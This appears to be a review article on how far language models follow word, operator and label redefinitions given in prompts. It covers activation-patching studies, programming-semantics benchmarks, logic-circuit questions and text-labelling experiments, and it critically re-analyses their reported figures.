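Each token of the input has its own activation, which each layer revises in turn. The series of activations at one token's position is called the *residual stream*. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information only from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the last position into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

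*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains patching with two short prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the activations from the first prompt, then runs the second to see the model's normal answer. The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one position and layer with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the city.

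The direction of copying affects what the experiment can show. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying activations from a prompt that works into one that fails shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows which are necessary for it. They also warn that if a model needs two pieces of information together, restoring either one alone may do nothing. The results apply only to the kinds of prompts the experimenter used.

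### Which positions restore the margin

In Wang's experiment, the conflict prompt is something like "In this game, small means big", followed by a request for a synonym of "small". In the neutral prompt, a neutral word replaces "small" in both places. Wang copied activations from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt, so the experiment tests what is sufficient to undo the interference.

Recovery, *R*, measures how much of the lost margin the patch restores:

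R = (patched margin − conflict margin) / (neutral margin − conflict margin)

Each margin is the difference between the two answers' logits. This equals the log-odds between them, because converting logits to log-probabilities shifts both by the same amount. Suppose the margin is 8 nats with a neutral word, 4 with the familiar word and 7 after patching. Then R is 3/4, so the patch restored three quarters of the lost margin. A negative R means the patch reduced the margin further.

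Wang patched three positions: the word the prompt defines ("small"), its new meaning ("big"), and "small" where it appears again in the question. Patching all three restored nearly the whole margin in each of the five models. The next column gives the best result from patching two positions at the same layer, and the last column gives the results of the donor test described below.

| Model | All three positions | Best two positions | All three, with "big" from another item |
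|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.99 | 0.89 | −4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tuned | 0.92 | 0.59 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 | 0.69 | −0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, tuned | 1.04 | 0.68 | −2.43 |
| OLMo-1B | 1.06 | 0.87 | −1.14 |

The best two positions to patch were always the two occurrences of "small". Patching only one could be harmful. In the base Qwen model, recovery was −2.46 when only the word in the definition was patched, −2.35 when only the word in the question was patched, and 0.89 when both were. This is probably because a single patch in effect gives the model a definition of one word and a question about another.

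Patching both occurrences of "small" near the start of the network restores much of the margin, as expected, because it is almost the same as typing the neutral word into the prompt. Patching "big" is more informative. That token is the same in both prompts, so its activation differs only because of the context before it, and "small" comes just before it. The extra recovery from patching "big" therefore suggests that the usual meaning of "small" has already affected how the model represents the new definition.

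That extra recovery is less certain than it appears in the table. Wang chose the layer where the three-position patch worked best, which puts the two-position patches at a disadvantage. When each combination could use its own best layer, patching the two occurrences of "small" at layers near the input could also restore much of the margin. Wang then repeatedly chose the layer and positions using some of the items and measured the extra recovery on the rest. It was positive on average in all five models, but the interval included zero for both tuned models.

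### Why lowering the distractor is not enough

In the donor test, Wang kept the patches for both occurrences of "small" but took the activation for "big" from a different item. Recovery fell for all 142 combinations of item and model, and the average margin ended below its starting value.

In the base Gemma-2-2B, the patch from the same item lowered the distractor's logit by 3.72 and raised the target's by 0.17, so the margin improved by 3.89 nats. The donor activation lowered the distractor's logit by 6.02 but the target's by 8.04, so the margin shrank by about 2 nats. In the other four models, the donor also lowered the distractor's logit more than the successful patch did, but the target's logit fell far more.

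Suppressing the familiar answer does not help if it also removes support for the answer the definition requires. A method for enforcing definitions would have to check the effect on both answers.

The donor test is weaker evidence of how the model links a word to its new meaning. A donor item usually has a different target, so its activation may represent "cold" where the prompt has "big". The resulting drop in the probability of "big" is unsurprising. Wang notes that a better test would use a donor with the same target word, which would separate the word itself from its connection to the definition.

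The patching results also cover only models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and only antonyms in the game-rule framing. Wang included an item only if its words were single tokens and the model showed interference on it, which left 32 items for four of the models and 14 for the tuned Gemma. Antonyms are also the only family in which prior strength did not predict interference, so the patching can't explain why stronger associations go with more interference in the other families.

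### When a later sentence undoes a definition

In Wang's prompts, the question immediately follows the definition, whereas a document usually has other text in between. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested whether putting one sentence in between changes the definition's effect. They used one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 30 common words, which make 870 ordered pairs.

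For the pair "letter" and "mouse", the prompt might instruct the model to interpret "letter" as if it were "mouse". The model then has to complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". Goworek and Dubossarsky recorded the probability of each word as the next token. When the sentence came immediately after the instruction, the redefinition raised the average probability of the substitute word ("letter" here) across all pairs from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

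They then added a sentence after the definition without saying the two were related. The sentence either used a word normally ("The mouse eats crumbs") or replaced it with the other word ("The letter eats crumbs"). The effect depended on the combination of definition and sentence.

| Definition | Sentence in between | Natural word for the gap | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "letter" means "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | mouse | "letter" stays ahead, with little change |
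| "letter" means "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | mouse | Reverses from "letter" to "mouse" |
| "mouse" means "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | letter | Reverses from "mouse" to "letter" |
| "mouse" means "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | letter | "mouse" becomes less likely but stays ahead |

Without a definition, the same sentences had little effect. "The letter eats crumbs" raised the probability of "mouse" in the sentence about the cat by 5 percentage points. Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model's predictions depend on both the definition and how later text uses the words, rather than following the definition as a fixed rule.

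They repeated the experiment with four other wordings of the instruction on 56 of the pairs. The reversals were more consistent across wordings than the weakening. In the second row of the table, the sentence raised the probability of "mouse" by 12 to 34 points. In the fourth row, the change in "mouse" ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 5, so a normal use of the redefined word may not reliably weaken the definition.

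A simpler explanation for the reversals is that the model may partly be repeating a recent word, since in both cases the word that gains probability has just appeared in the intervening sentence. In the wording that applied the definition to the rest of the conversation, after the instruction that "mouse" means "letter", the sentence about a letter eating crumbs raised the probability of "letter" by 50 points where a letter belonged in the gap and by 52 where a mouse did. Because the increase was nearly the same in both cases, it looks more like repetition than reasoning about definitions. However, repetition can't fully explain the reversals, because the sentences had so little effect when there was no definition. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations.

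The correct completion is also debatable. An instruction to interpret "letter" as "mouse" applies to reading the word "letter", which the sentence about the cat doesn't contain, so someone could follow the instruction and still write "mouse" in the gap. One of the four rewordings made this explicit by telling the model to change only how it interpreted the words and not how it produced them. Under that instruction, the natural word is correct. Yet when "mouse" meant "letter", adding the sentence about the letter lowered the average probability of "mouse" in a gap meant for "letter" by 33 percentage points, so that probability must have been at least 33% beforehand. In this case, the reversal brought the model closer to following the instruction.

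## Programs and circuits with redefined symbols

In the earlier tests, a redefined word usually affected one short answer, but a redefined symbol can appear on every line of a program, and a wrong result on one line carries over to the next. Programs also avoid most of the disputes over answer keys found in the contract tests, because an interpreter can run each program under the new rules and compute the correct result. Redefined operators also occur in ordinary programming. Python, for example, lets a programmer define a data type for which "+" subtracts.

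### One rule for addition

A *formal semantics* is a set of rules that fixes exactly what each construct in a programming language does. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, wrote such rules for a small language resembling C and used them to build a benchmark, PLSemanticsBench. Each rule describes one step in running a program. Without some bookkeeping symbols, the rule for adding two numbers is:

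If v₃ = v₁ + v₂, then "v₁ + v₂" becomes v₃.

The plus sign outside the quotation marks means ordinary addition. The one inside is just a character in the program, and changing the condition gives it a new meaning:

If v₃ = v₁ − v₂, then "v₁ + v₂" becomes v₃.

The benchmark has two altered versions of the language. In the *swapped* version, pairs of familiar operators trade meanings: plus with minus, times with divide, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". The table traces a three-line program under the standard and the swapped rules.

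| Line | Standard rules | Swapped rules |
|---|---|---|
| x = 8 | x is 8 | x is 8 |
| y = (x + 4) | y is 12 | y is 4 |
| z = (y * 2) | z is 24 | z is 2 |

A model that uses ordinary addition on the second line but divides correctly on the third gets 6 for z. If it follows the redefinition on the second line but not on the third, it gets 8. Thimmaiah and colleagues count an answer as correct only if every variable is right, so either mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

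The *unfamiliar* version replaces operators and control words, such as "while" and "if", with characters from Caucasian Albanian, a script that models rarely encounter. The program still does the same thing, but the model can learn what each character means only from the stated rules.

Like the neutral words in Wang's experiment, the unfamiliar characters have no usual meaning to compete with the rule. If accuracy falls equally with unfamiliar characters and swapped symbols, the likely cause is the general difficulty of applying many new rules. A larger fall with swapped symbols suggests that their usual meanings are interfering.

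### Models, tasks and programs

The prompt contained the language's grammar, all its rules, a program and one worked example, along with an instruction to use only those rules. The example has a slot for whichever symbol means addition, so the swapped version presumably showed 10 − 23 giving 33. If so, the model had an example of the new meaning as well as the rule.

The 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Four are non-reasoning models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The other seven are reasoning models: o3-mini, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ 32B and three Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its R1 model.

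In the main task, the model had to give the final value of every variable. In a narrower task, it received the variables' current values and had to list, in order, the rules that would run a single statement. In the hardest task, it had to write a full trace, listing every rule in order and the value of every variable after each one.

The programs came from three sources.

| Programs | Number | Median lines | Median steps when run |
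|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted by hand from coding problems | 162 | 19 | 20 |
| Translated from C++ by a language model | 165 | 106 | 180 |
| Generated at random by software | 165 | 794 | 190 |

Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote all the rules in two notations. The 78 rules of the *small-step* notation divide the work into smaller steps than the 36 rules of the *K* notation. Running "y = (x + 4)" takes five small-step rules: start on the right-hand side, start on the left operand, look up x, add, and store the result. It takes three K rules: look up x, add, and store the result.

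They also checked that the models could read these notations. A model saw a plain-English description and picked the matching rule from five, or saw a rule and picked the matching description. The wrong options were closely related rules where possible. Most models scored near 100% on the standard, swapped and unfamiliar versions, but Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini scored only about 80% to 90% when picking small-step rules. Misreading the notation therefore can't explain most of the later errors, although recognising a rule is much easier than applying it correctly 20 times in a row.

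### Results on short programs

The table gives the percentage of hand-adapted programs for which each model got every variable right with the small-step rules. "Direct" means a non-reasoning model gave only its answer, and "step by step" means it explained its work first. The last column shows how much lower accuracy was with swapped symbols than with unfamiliar ones.

| Model | No rules | Standard | Swapped | Unfamiliar | Extra fall when swapped |
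|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Non-reasoning, direct* | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 33 | 28 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50 | 33 | 4 | 19 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 25 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 24 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| *Non-reasoning, step by step* | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73 | 68 | 4 | 41 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81 | 69 | 3 | 33 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 65 | 3 | 27 | 24 |
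| *Reasoning* | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 65 | 58 | 2 | 29 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 80 | 89 | 2 | 59 | 57 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 2 |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy of up to 90% under standard rules and drops of 40 to 60 points, but in the full results, three models reach 100% in at least one of the two notations, and DeepSeek-Qwen 32B drops by 92 points when the symbols are swapped. Repeated runs of the reasoning models gave similar results, with a standard deviation of at most 5.2 points.

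High accuracy under the standard rules is weak evidence that a model follows them, so the altered versions are a better test. GPT-5-mini got every program right under the standard rules without seeing them, presumably because the language works like C.

The direct answers are weak evidence, because accuracy under the standard rules was only 24% to 33% and had little room to fall. When the models wrote out their steps, accuracy under the standard rules rose to between 65% and 77%, but accuracy with swapped symbols stayed at 4% or below. Some of that failure is general difficulty, since accuracy also fell with unfamiliar symbols. GPT-4o-mini lost 38 points with unfamiliar symbols and a further 24 with swapped ones, and Qwen2.5 32B lost 36 and a further 30. For Qwen2.5 14B and Llama, the prior seems to account for more of the fall than general difficulty.

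Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-Qwen 14B's drop divides about evenly between the two causes. The prior appears to cause most of the drop in five others. QwQ lost 12 points with unfamiliar symbols and another 79 with swapped ones, while GPT-5-mini lost 1 and another 20. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, DeepSeek-Llama and o3-mini show the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost nothing in either version, so a model can set aside the usual meanings of a dozen operators at once, at least in short programs.

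The unfamiliar version should have been harder in other ways, which strengthens the case that learned meanings influenced the models. It replaces every operator and control word, whereas the swapped version changes only 12 operators. The rare characters also raise the median program length from 81 tokens to 142. To test whether length mattered, Thimmaiah and colleagues reran GPT-4o-mini with single-token characters. Its accuracy did not improve, but they tried this only on one of the weakest models.

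However, a model's accuracy can fall a long way even if it misreads only a small share of symbols. Suppose a program takes 20 steps, errors are independent, and any error makes the result wrong. A model that misreads a symbol on 1.2% of steps would then get 79% of programs right, which is GPT-5-mini's score with swapped symbols. An error rate of about 12% would lower accuracy to QwQ's 7%. QwQ may therefore have applied the new meanings most of the time, although a model that ignored them completely would also score close to zero.

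The notation of the rules also mattered. QwQ got 71% of the swapped programs right with the K rules, but 7% with the small-step rules. The model's prior about the plus sign is the same in both cases, so the strength of that prior can't explain the difference. K writes arithmetic addition as "+Int", which distinguishes it from the program's "+", and this may have helped QwQ. But o3-mini did worse with the K rules (41%) than with the small-step rules (63%), so this can't be the full explanation.

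It is unclear whether Thimmaiah and colleagues rewrote the programs to suit the new rules, and this affects the whole comparison. They write in one place that the programs stay the same while the rules change, but in another they describe rewriting the programs. If the text stayed the same, swapping the meanings of "less than" and "greater than" would change how often loops run, so some swapped programs would need more or less work than the originals. If they rewrote the programs, every version does the same work and the comparison is cleaner.

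### Longer programs

For the longer programs, Thimmaiah and colleagues report results for only three models. These results also use the small-step rules.

| Programs and model | Standard | Swapped | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated: QwQ 32B | 82 | 4 | 63 |
| Translated: GPT-5-mini | 95 | 65 | 90 |
| Translated: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 87 | 93 |
| Generated: QwQ 32B | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Generated: GPT-5-mini | 55 | 17 | 23 |
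| Generated: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 39 | 47 |

On the translated programs, GPT-5-mini still lost far more points with swapped symbols than with unfamiliar ones. On the generated programs, it lost 32 points with unfamiliar symbols and only 6 more with swapped ones, so most of the drop seems to come from general difficulty. Most of Gemini's drop under the small-step rules also occurred with unfamiliar symbols. Under the K rules, it lost 20 points with unfamiliar symbols and a further 23 with swapped ones, so the symbols' learned meanings may still account for about half of the drop. QwQ failed on nearly all the generated programs even under the standard rules, so its scores can't show how much each cause contributed.

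The number of steps probably isn't the whole explanation, since the translated and generated programs take about equally long to run. The generated ones have far more text, deeper nesting and more complicated dependencies among their variables. Using rare characters also roughly doubles their length, from about 9,200 tokens to 19,000. If that extra length lowered accuracy with unfamiliar symbols, the comparison would underestimate the effect of the prior.

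All-or-nothing scoring gives the models lower scores on these programs than scoring each variable separately would. Under the standard rules, Gemini got 69% of the generated programs completely right but 95% of the variables in an average program. With swapped symbols, it got 39% of the programs and 71% of the variables.

### Choosing rules and writing full traces

When models only had to list the rules for one statement, swapped symbols were rarely harder than unfamiliar ones. With the small-step rules, no model scored more than two points lower with swapped symbols than with unfamiliar ones. With the K rules, only o3-mini (65% against 84%) and DeepSeek-Llama (10% against 27%) scored more than four points lower. Thimmaiah and colleagues attribute the errors in this task to the symbols' usual meanings, but most models' scores are better explained by general difficulty.

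This task may be easier because a model can find the rule for "+" by looking for "+" in the list, without working out what the rule does. To find the final value of a variable, the model has to carry out the operation, and the symbol's usual meaning could also interfere at that step.

Only four models produced any fully correct traces, even on the short programs. The best score was 35%, which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached with swapped symbols and again with unfamiliar ones, compared with 32% under the standard rules. GPT-5-mini scored between 15% and 17% in all three versions. These low scores are very weak evidence about priors, because the models score about as low when every symbol has its usual meaning. The exception is o3-mini, whose score with the K rules fell from 19% to 3% with swapped symbols but only to 13% with unfamiliar ones.

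Gemini found the final values for 99% of the same programs under the standard rules, so it could evidently run them. It struggled to name every rule in the expected order. Some of these failures may also come from the format. The worked example in the prompt lists the small-step rule for evaluating a loop's condition only once, but the rule strictly applies again at each step of the evaluation, so a model that followed the rules exactly could fail.

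### When unfamiliar symbols do more harm

A follow-up by largely the same group seems to contradict the main result. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. On the hand-adapted programs, accuracy fell by a median of 19 points with swapped symbols and 32 with unfamiliar ones.

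The reversal probably comes from the choice of errors. Marinov and colleagues made five faulty copies of each valid program: one divides by zero, one takes a remainder after division by zero, one uses an undeclared variable, and two put "break" or "continue" outside a loop. Swapping changes the symbol for division but not the remainder sign, "break" or "continue". A model that ignored the swap completely would therefore miss mainly the division errors, which make up one sixth of the test, or about 17 points of accuracy. The three strongest models lost between 18 and 27 points. The unfamiliar version also replaces "break" and "continue", so it directly affects more of the errors.

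The smaller fall with swapped symbols therefore does not show that models resisted the prior. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, the strongest model on these programs, still showed the original pattern. With the K rules, its accuracy fell from 99% to 77% with swapped symbols but only to 98% with unfamiliar ones.

### Redefined operators in circuit questions

In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) tested semantic override in digital logic, where components called gates combine values of 1 (true) or 0 (false). They gave three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) 30 short questions containing traps. For some questions, the correct response is to reject a false premise or point out missing information. The researchers sorted wrong answers into five categories.

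| Error | What the model does | Example from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | Uses the usual meaning despite a redefinition | Treats a redefined product as an ordinary one |
| Assumption injection | Commits to one reading of an incomplete question | Assumes that a reset signal of 1 clears a circuit's memory |
| Constraint dropping | Loses a condition on the answer | Solves F = (not F) or A as F = 1, without requiring A to be 1 |
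| Task misread | Answers a different question | Solves a false law, A + AB = B, as if it were an equation |
| Non-sequitur generalization | Brings in an unrequested framework | Concludes from a contradictory premise that everything equals 0 |

The clearest case of semantic override involved a logic question that redefined AB. In logic notation, AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". The question defined AB as A + B and asked for a simpler form of AB + A′B. With the new meaning, the expression becomes "A or B, or not A or B", which is always true, so the answer is 1. With the usual meaning, it simplifies to B. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered B, while Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the new definition.

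Even this example depends on reading "AB = A + B" as a definition. As an ordinary equation, it holds only when A and B are equal, and the expression still simplifies to B. Writing "AB now means A or B" in the prompt would leave less doubt about why the two models failed.

Claude made the opposite choice on a question about a NAND gate. A NAND gate normally outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, but the question described one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, as an AND gate does. Claude rejected the description and used the standard behaviour, while GPT-5.2 Pro accepted it. Thota and colleagues count Claude's answer as semantic override if the scoring requires the model to follow the local definition. But elsewhere in the same test, a model earns credit for rejecting a false law. The prompt needs to make clear whether an unusual statement is a redefinition or a mistake, which this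 one may not have done.

Very few of the questions test redefinition. The reported accuracies for that group are 85.7%, 85.7% and 71.4%, which correspond to six, six and five correct answers out of seven. With only seven questions, a score of six is compatible with a true accuracy from about 49% to 97%.

The published results are also inconsistent. The scores for each group of questions imply two errors each for Claude and GPT, but their overall accuracy of 90% implies three each. Gemini's overall accuracy of 80% implies six errors, but the detailed list of failures marks eight of its answers wrong. According to the text, semantic override is the most common error in all three models, but in the detailed list it accounts for only three wrong answers, while assumption injection accounts for seven. Those three cases show that late-2025 models could still give answers that fit a symbol's usual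 meaning, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happened.

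## Text labelling with a supplied definition

An interpreter can settle what a program computes, but whether a message is toxic depends on the definition, and definitions vary. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of the message "you are awful at this". The table compares that message with three of the definitions from the paper's experiments.

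| Setting | Definition, in brief | Toxic? |
|---|---|---|
| Online game | Insults or personal attacks on other players, open or veiled | Yes |
| Discussion forum | Rude or disrespectful comments likely to make someone leave | Probably |
| Hate-speech policy | Hatred or insults aimed at a group because of race, religion, gender or a similar attribute | No |

No single definition of toxicity gives the right label in all three settings. Researchers and platforms that use models to label text therefore put their own definition in the prompt and hope it replaces whatever the model would otherwise use.

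### Nine models and five datasets

Casanova and colleagues tested this with nine models released between 2023 and early 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several from the Llama and Mistral families. The texts came from five datasets that people had already labelled: two sets of social media posts, chat from online games, comments on Fox News articles, and forum comments. Each model labelled 1,000 texts from each dataset and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

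The simplest prompt only named the task. Others added the dataset's official definition, four labelled examples, or both. Another group gave the model a definition from somewhere else, such as a hate-speech definition for game chat. In two more conditions, a program called DSPy chose the examples.

### The model's own concept of toxicity

Casanova and colleagues also measured how closely each model's own concept matched the official definition. They asked the model to describe in its own words what counts as toxic, for example, and compared its description with the official definition using a sentence encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The final score is the average similarity across six encoders.

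Across 54 model-dataset pairs (the nine models on the five datasets and one more), this score had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy when the prompt gave only the task's name. Much of that correlation comes from differences between datasets. For example, the forum comments had both the lowest similarity and the lowest accuracy. After removing these differences, Casanova and colleagues found a partial correlation of 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), so similarity accounts for about a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Three measures of whether the models had memorised the texts showed no positive relation with accuracy.

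This correlation fits the idea that a model labels text by its own concept, but it is not strong evidence for it because the calculation controls for the dataset and not for the model. A more capable model may both describe toxicity better and label text better, without one causing the other. The correlation also stayed positive when the prompt included the official definition, which could mean that the model's own concept still mattered, but general ability would produce the same result.

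### How many errors the definition corrects

Across all the prompts that added something, the models corrected 34.8% of their initial errors. They corrected 51.8% of the errors they had made with 60% to 70% confidence, but only 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence.

The 34.8% figure is easy to misread as the effect of supplying the right definition. It also includes prompts with definitions from other datasets, which give a model no particular reason to move towards the official labels. The study's other results make it possible to estimate the effect of the official definition alone. With that definition in the prompt, the models changed 11.3% of their labels, and average accuracy rose by 1.7 points. Each text has only two possible labels, so every change either corrects an error or creates one:

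corrected + broken = 11.3

corrected − broken = 1.7

The right definition therefore corrected about 6.5% of all labels and made about 4.8% wrong. Since the models had been wrong on 19.7% of texts, it corrected about 33% of their errors (the rescue rate) and spoiled about 6% of their correct labels (the corruption rate). Including the wrong definitions thus made little difference to the headline figure.

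Casanova and colleagues report in their text that the official definition gave an average gain of 2.2 points, but the average across all nine models in their table is 1.7. The 2.2 figure matches the average for the six models in their main statistical analysis.

| Models | Task name only | Official definition | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six core models | 79.55% | 81.70% | 2.15 |
| Three added models | 81.8% | 82.6% | 0.8 |
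| All nine | 80.3% | 82.0% | 1.7 |

One of the added models, Qwen-2.5-72B, became 1.1 points less accurate with the definition.

Giving help in several rounds worked no better. For the six core models, Casanova and colleagues took up to 100 initial errors per dataset and gave the model labelled examples, then the official definition, and finally a request to reconsider. The models had corrected 7.5% of the errors after the examples, 16.3% after the definition and 18.7% after the request to reconsider. Among errors made with more than 90% confidence, the final share was only 8.5%.

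Surprisingly, three rounds of help corrected fewer errors than a single prompt did. One likely reason is that the model could see its earlier answers and confidence scores in each round, which may have made it more likely to repeat them. If so, the 18.7% partly reflects this effect, and a fresh prompt with the same material might correct more errors.

### Definitions do change the labels

In the same study, however, when Casanova and colleagues supplied definitions from elsewhere, the models labelled fewer texts as toxic under narrow definitions and more under broad ones. The third column shows how far the models' share of positive labels was above or below the share in the human labels.

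| Definition supplied | Scope | Difference in positive labels (points) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter hate speech | Narrow | −12.1 | 88.1% |
| Fox News hate speech | Narrow | −7.2 | 90.6% |
| Game chat, five categories | Medium | +0.5 | 86.5% |
| Offensive language | Medium | +5.1 | 89.1% |
| General toxicity | Broad | +8.8 | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity | Broad | +13.1 | 88.5% |

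The 25-point difference between the narrowest and broadest definitions makes it unlikely that models ignore definitions. The choice of definition also affected accuracy on the Fox News comments, where the six core models averaged 78.4% with the Twitter hate-speech definition and 61.6% with the gaming one.

Casanova and colleagues also report that the Fox News hate-speech definition, used as a wrong definition, scored higher (82.6%) than the official definitions (82.0%). This doesn't show that the wrong definition was better, because the 82.6% comes from an easier set of texts. It excludes the Fox News comments, where the models did worse than on every other dataset but one.

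Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition the model received, and it was 87% with no definition. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a model can correctly assign high confidence that a message fits the definition in its prompt when the dataset's labellers used a different one that the prompt doesn't mention. But a platform can't use confidence scores to detect that it has put the wrong policy in the prompt.

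### Labels that trade definitions

*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) uses four datasets to test models with the category names exchanged, so that the supplied definition and the label's usual meaning give different answers. This is a harsher test than changing a definition's scope, which moves the boundary of a category. The most familiar task asks whether a second sentence follows from a first ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "A doctor is eating lunch" contradicts a sentence about a doctor performing surgery. If the prompt attaches the definition of contradiction to the word "entailment", a model that follows the prompt should answer "entailment" for this pair.

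They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement with the answer key and 0 for chance. With *p* labels there are *p*! ways to pair labels with definitions, and only one is correct. The score for swapped definitions is the average over the others:

average MCC = (sum of the MCCs for all incorrect pairings) / (*p*! − 1)

GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct pairing and an average of 0.74 with the incorrect ones. It followed nearly all the swaps if the testers changed the answer key to match each one, but ignored nearly all of them if the testers kept the original key.

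Mohammadi and colleagues don't mention changing the answer key. In their opening example, Llama 3 chooses the label that the prompt attaches to the neutral definition, and they call this a misclassification. So they almost certainly kept the original key, which means a model that follows the prompt should score badly.

How badly can be calculated. The GPT-4 sample had 500 cases per label. With three equally common labels, and answers spread equally among them, the formula reduces to:

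MCC = (accuracy − 1/3) / (2/3)

There are five incorrect pairings. Three exchange two definitions and leave one in place, so a model that follows them perfectly matches the original key a third of the time and scores 0. The other two move all three definitions, so the same model never matches the key and scores −0.5. Its average is:

(3 × 0 + 2 × (−0.5)) / 5 = −0.2

GPT-4's score of 0.74 is far above −0.2. Full compliance would give about −0.17 after allowing for the errors GPT-4 made with the correct definitions, if those errors were evenly spread. A score of 0.74 is consistent with GPT-4 following the swapped definitions about 9% of the time and the usual meanings otherwise. If the swaps also caused some errors through confusion, the share is even lower. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models generally prioritize the supplied definitions, but their scores show the opposite if the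 answer key stayed the same when the definitions were swapped.

On a dataset with the labels "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal", GPT-4's score fell from 0.42 to 0.27. The same arithmetic suggests that it followed the swapped definitions about 30% of the time. That estimate is rougher because errors between "hate speech" and "offensive" are unlikely to be evenly spread.

The wording of the prompt may partly explain GPT-4's errors. The fixed definition of entailment was that the first sentence entails the second. After a swap, the prompt could therefore define "neutral" as meaning that the first sentence entails the second, which looks more like a typing error than a new convention.

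Mohammadi and colleagues also corrupted the definitions without swapping them. A slightly wrong version defined entailment as the second sentence being possibly true, rather than necessarily true. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with both this version and the correct one. If it had applied the looser wording, it would have labelled many neutral pairs as entailment and scored lower. When the definitions were flatly wrong, GPT-4 declined to answer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did answer, but its score fell from 0.36 to 0.08. The wrong definitions clearly affected its answers, but the score doesn't show whether it was following them or was confused by them.

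All four models are now very old. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and the others have at most 8 billion parameters.

### Codebooks in political science

Social scientists write their labelling rules in *codebooks*, which contain a definition of each category and instructions for difficult cases. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) counted separately how often a model followed a reassigned definition and how often it kept the original label, which avoided the problem with the answer key. They tested models on news reports about protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. The rows don't always add up to 100% because some answers weren't valid labels.

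| Texts and model | Followed new definition | Kept original label | Chose another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests: Mistral-7B | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% |
| Protests: Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 57.0% | 18.5% |
| Violence: Mistral-7B | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% |
| Violence: Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 45.0% | 30.5% |
| Manifestos: Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Manifestos: Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

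On all three kinds of text, both models kept the original label more often than they followed the new definition. The Llama figures are less certain because they come from 200 documents per dataset and a single reassignment.

The last column shows that many answers fit neither the new definition nor the original label, so the learned meaning of the label can't account for them all. Some would have been wrong even with the original codebook, with which Mistral's F1 scores on the three datasets were only 0.66, 0.55 and 0.40. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false ones. But the ordinary difficulty of the task doesn't explain why answers so consistently follow the original label more often than the new definition.

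Worked examples had a much larger effect than definitions. Mishra and colleagues reassigned every definition and added labelled examples similar to the text in question. When the examples kept their original labels, Mistral's F1 against the new definitions was about 0.02. When the examples carried the new labels, it averaged between 0.49 and 0.70. So the model could use the new labels, but the written definitions alone weren't enough to make it do so. Even with the relabelled examples, it may not have used the definitions. On the violence and manifesto texts in the ordinary version of the task, copying the most common label among the retrieved examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that examples brought.

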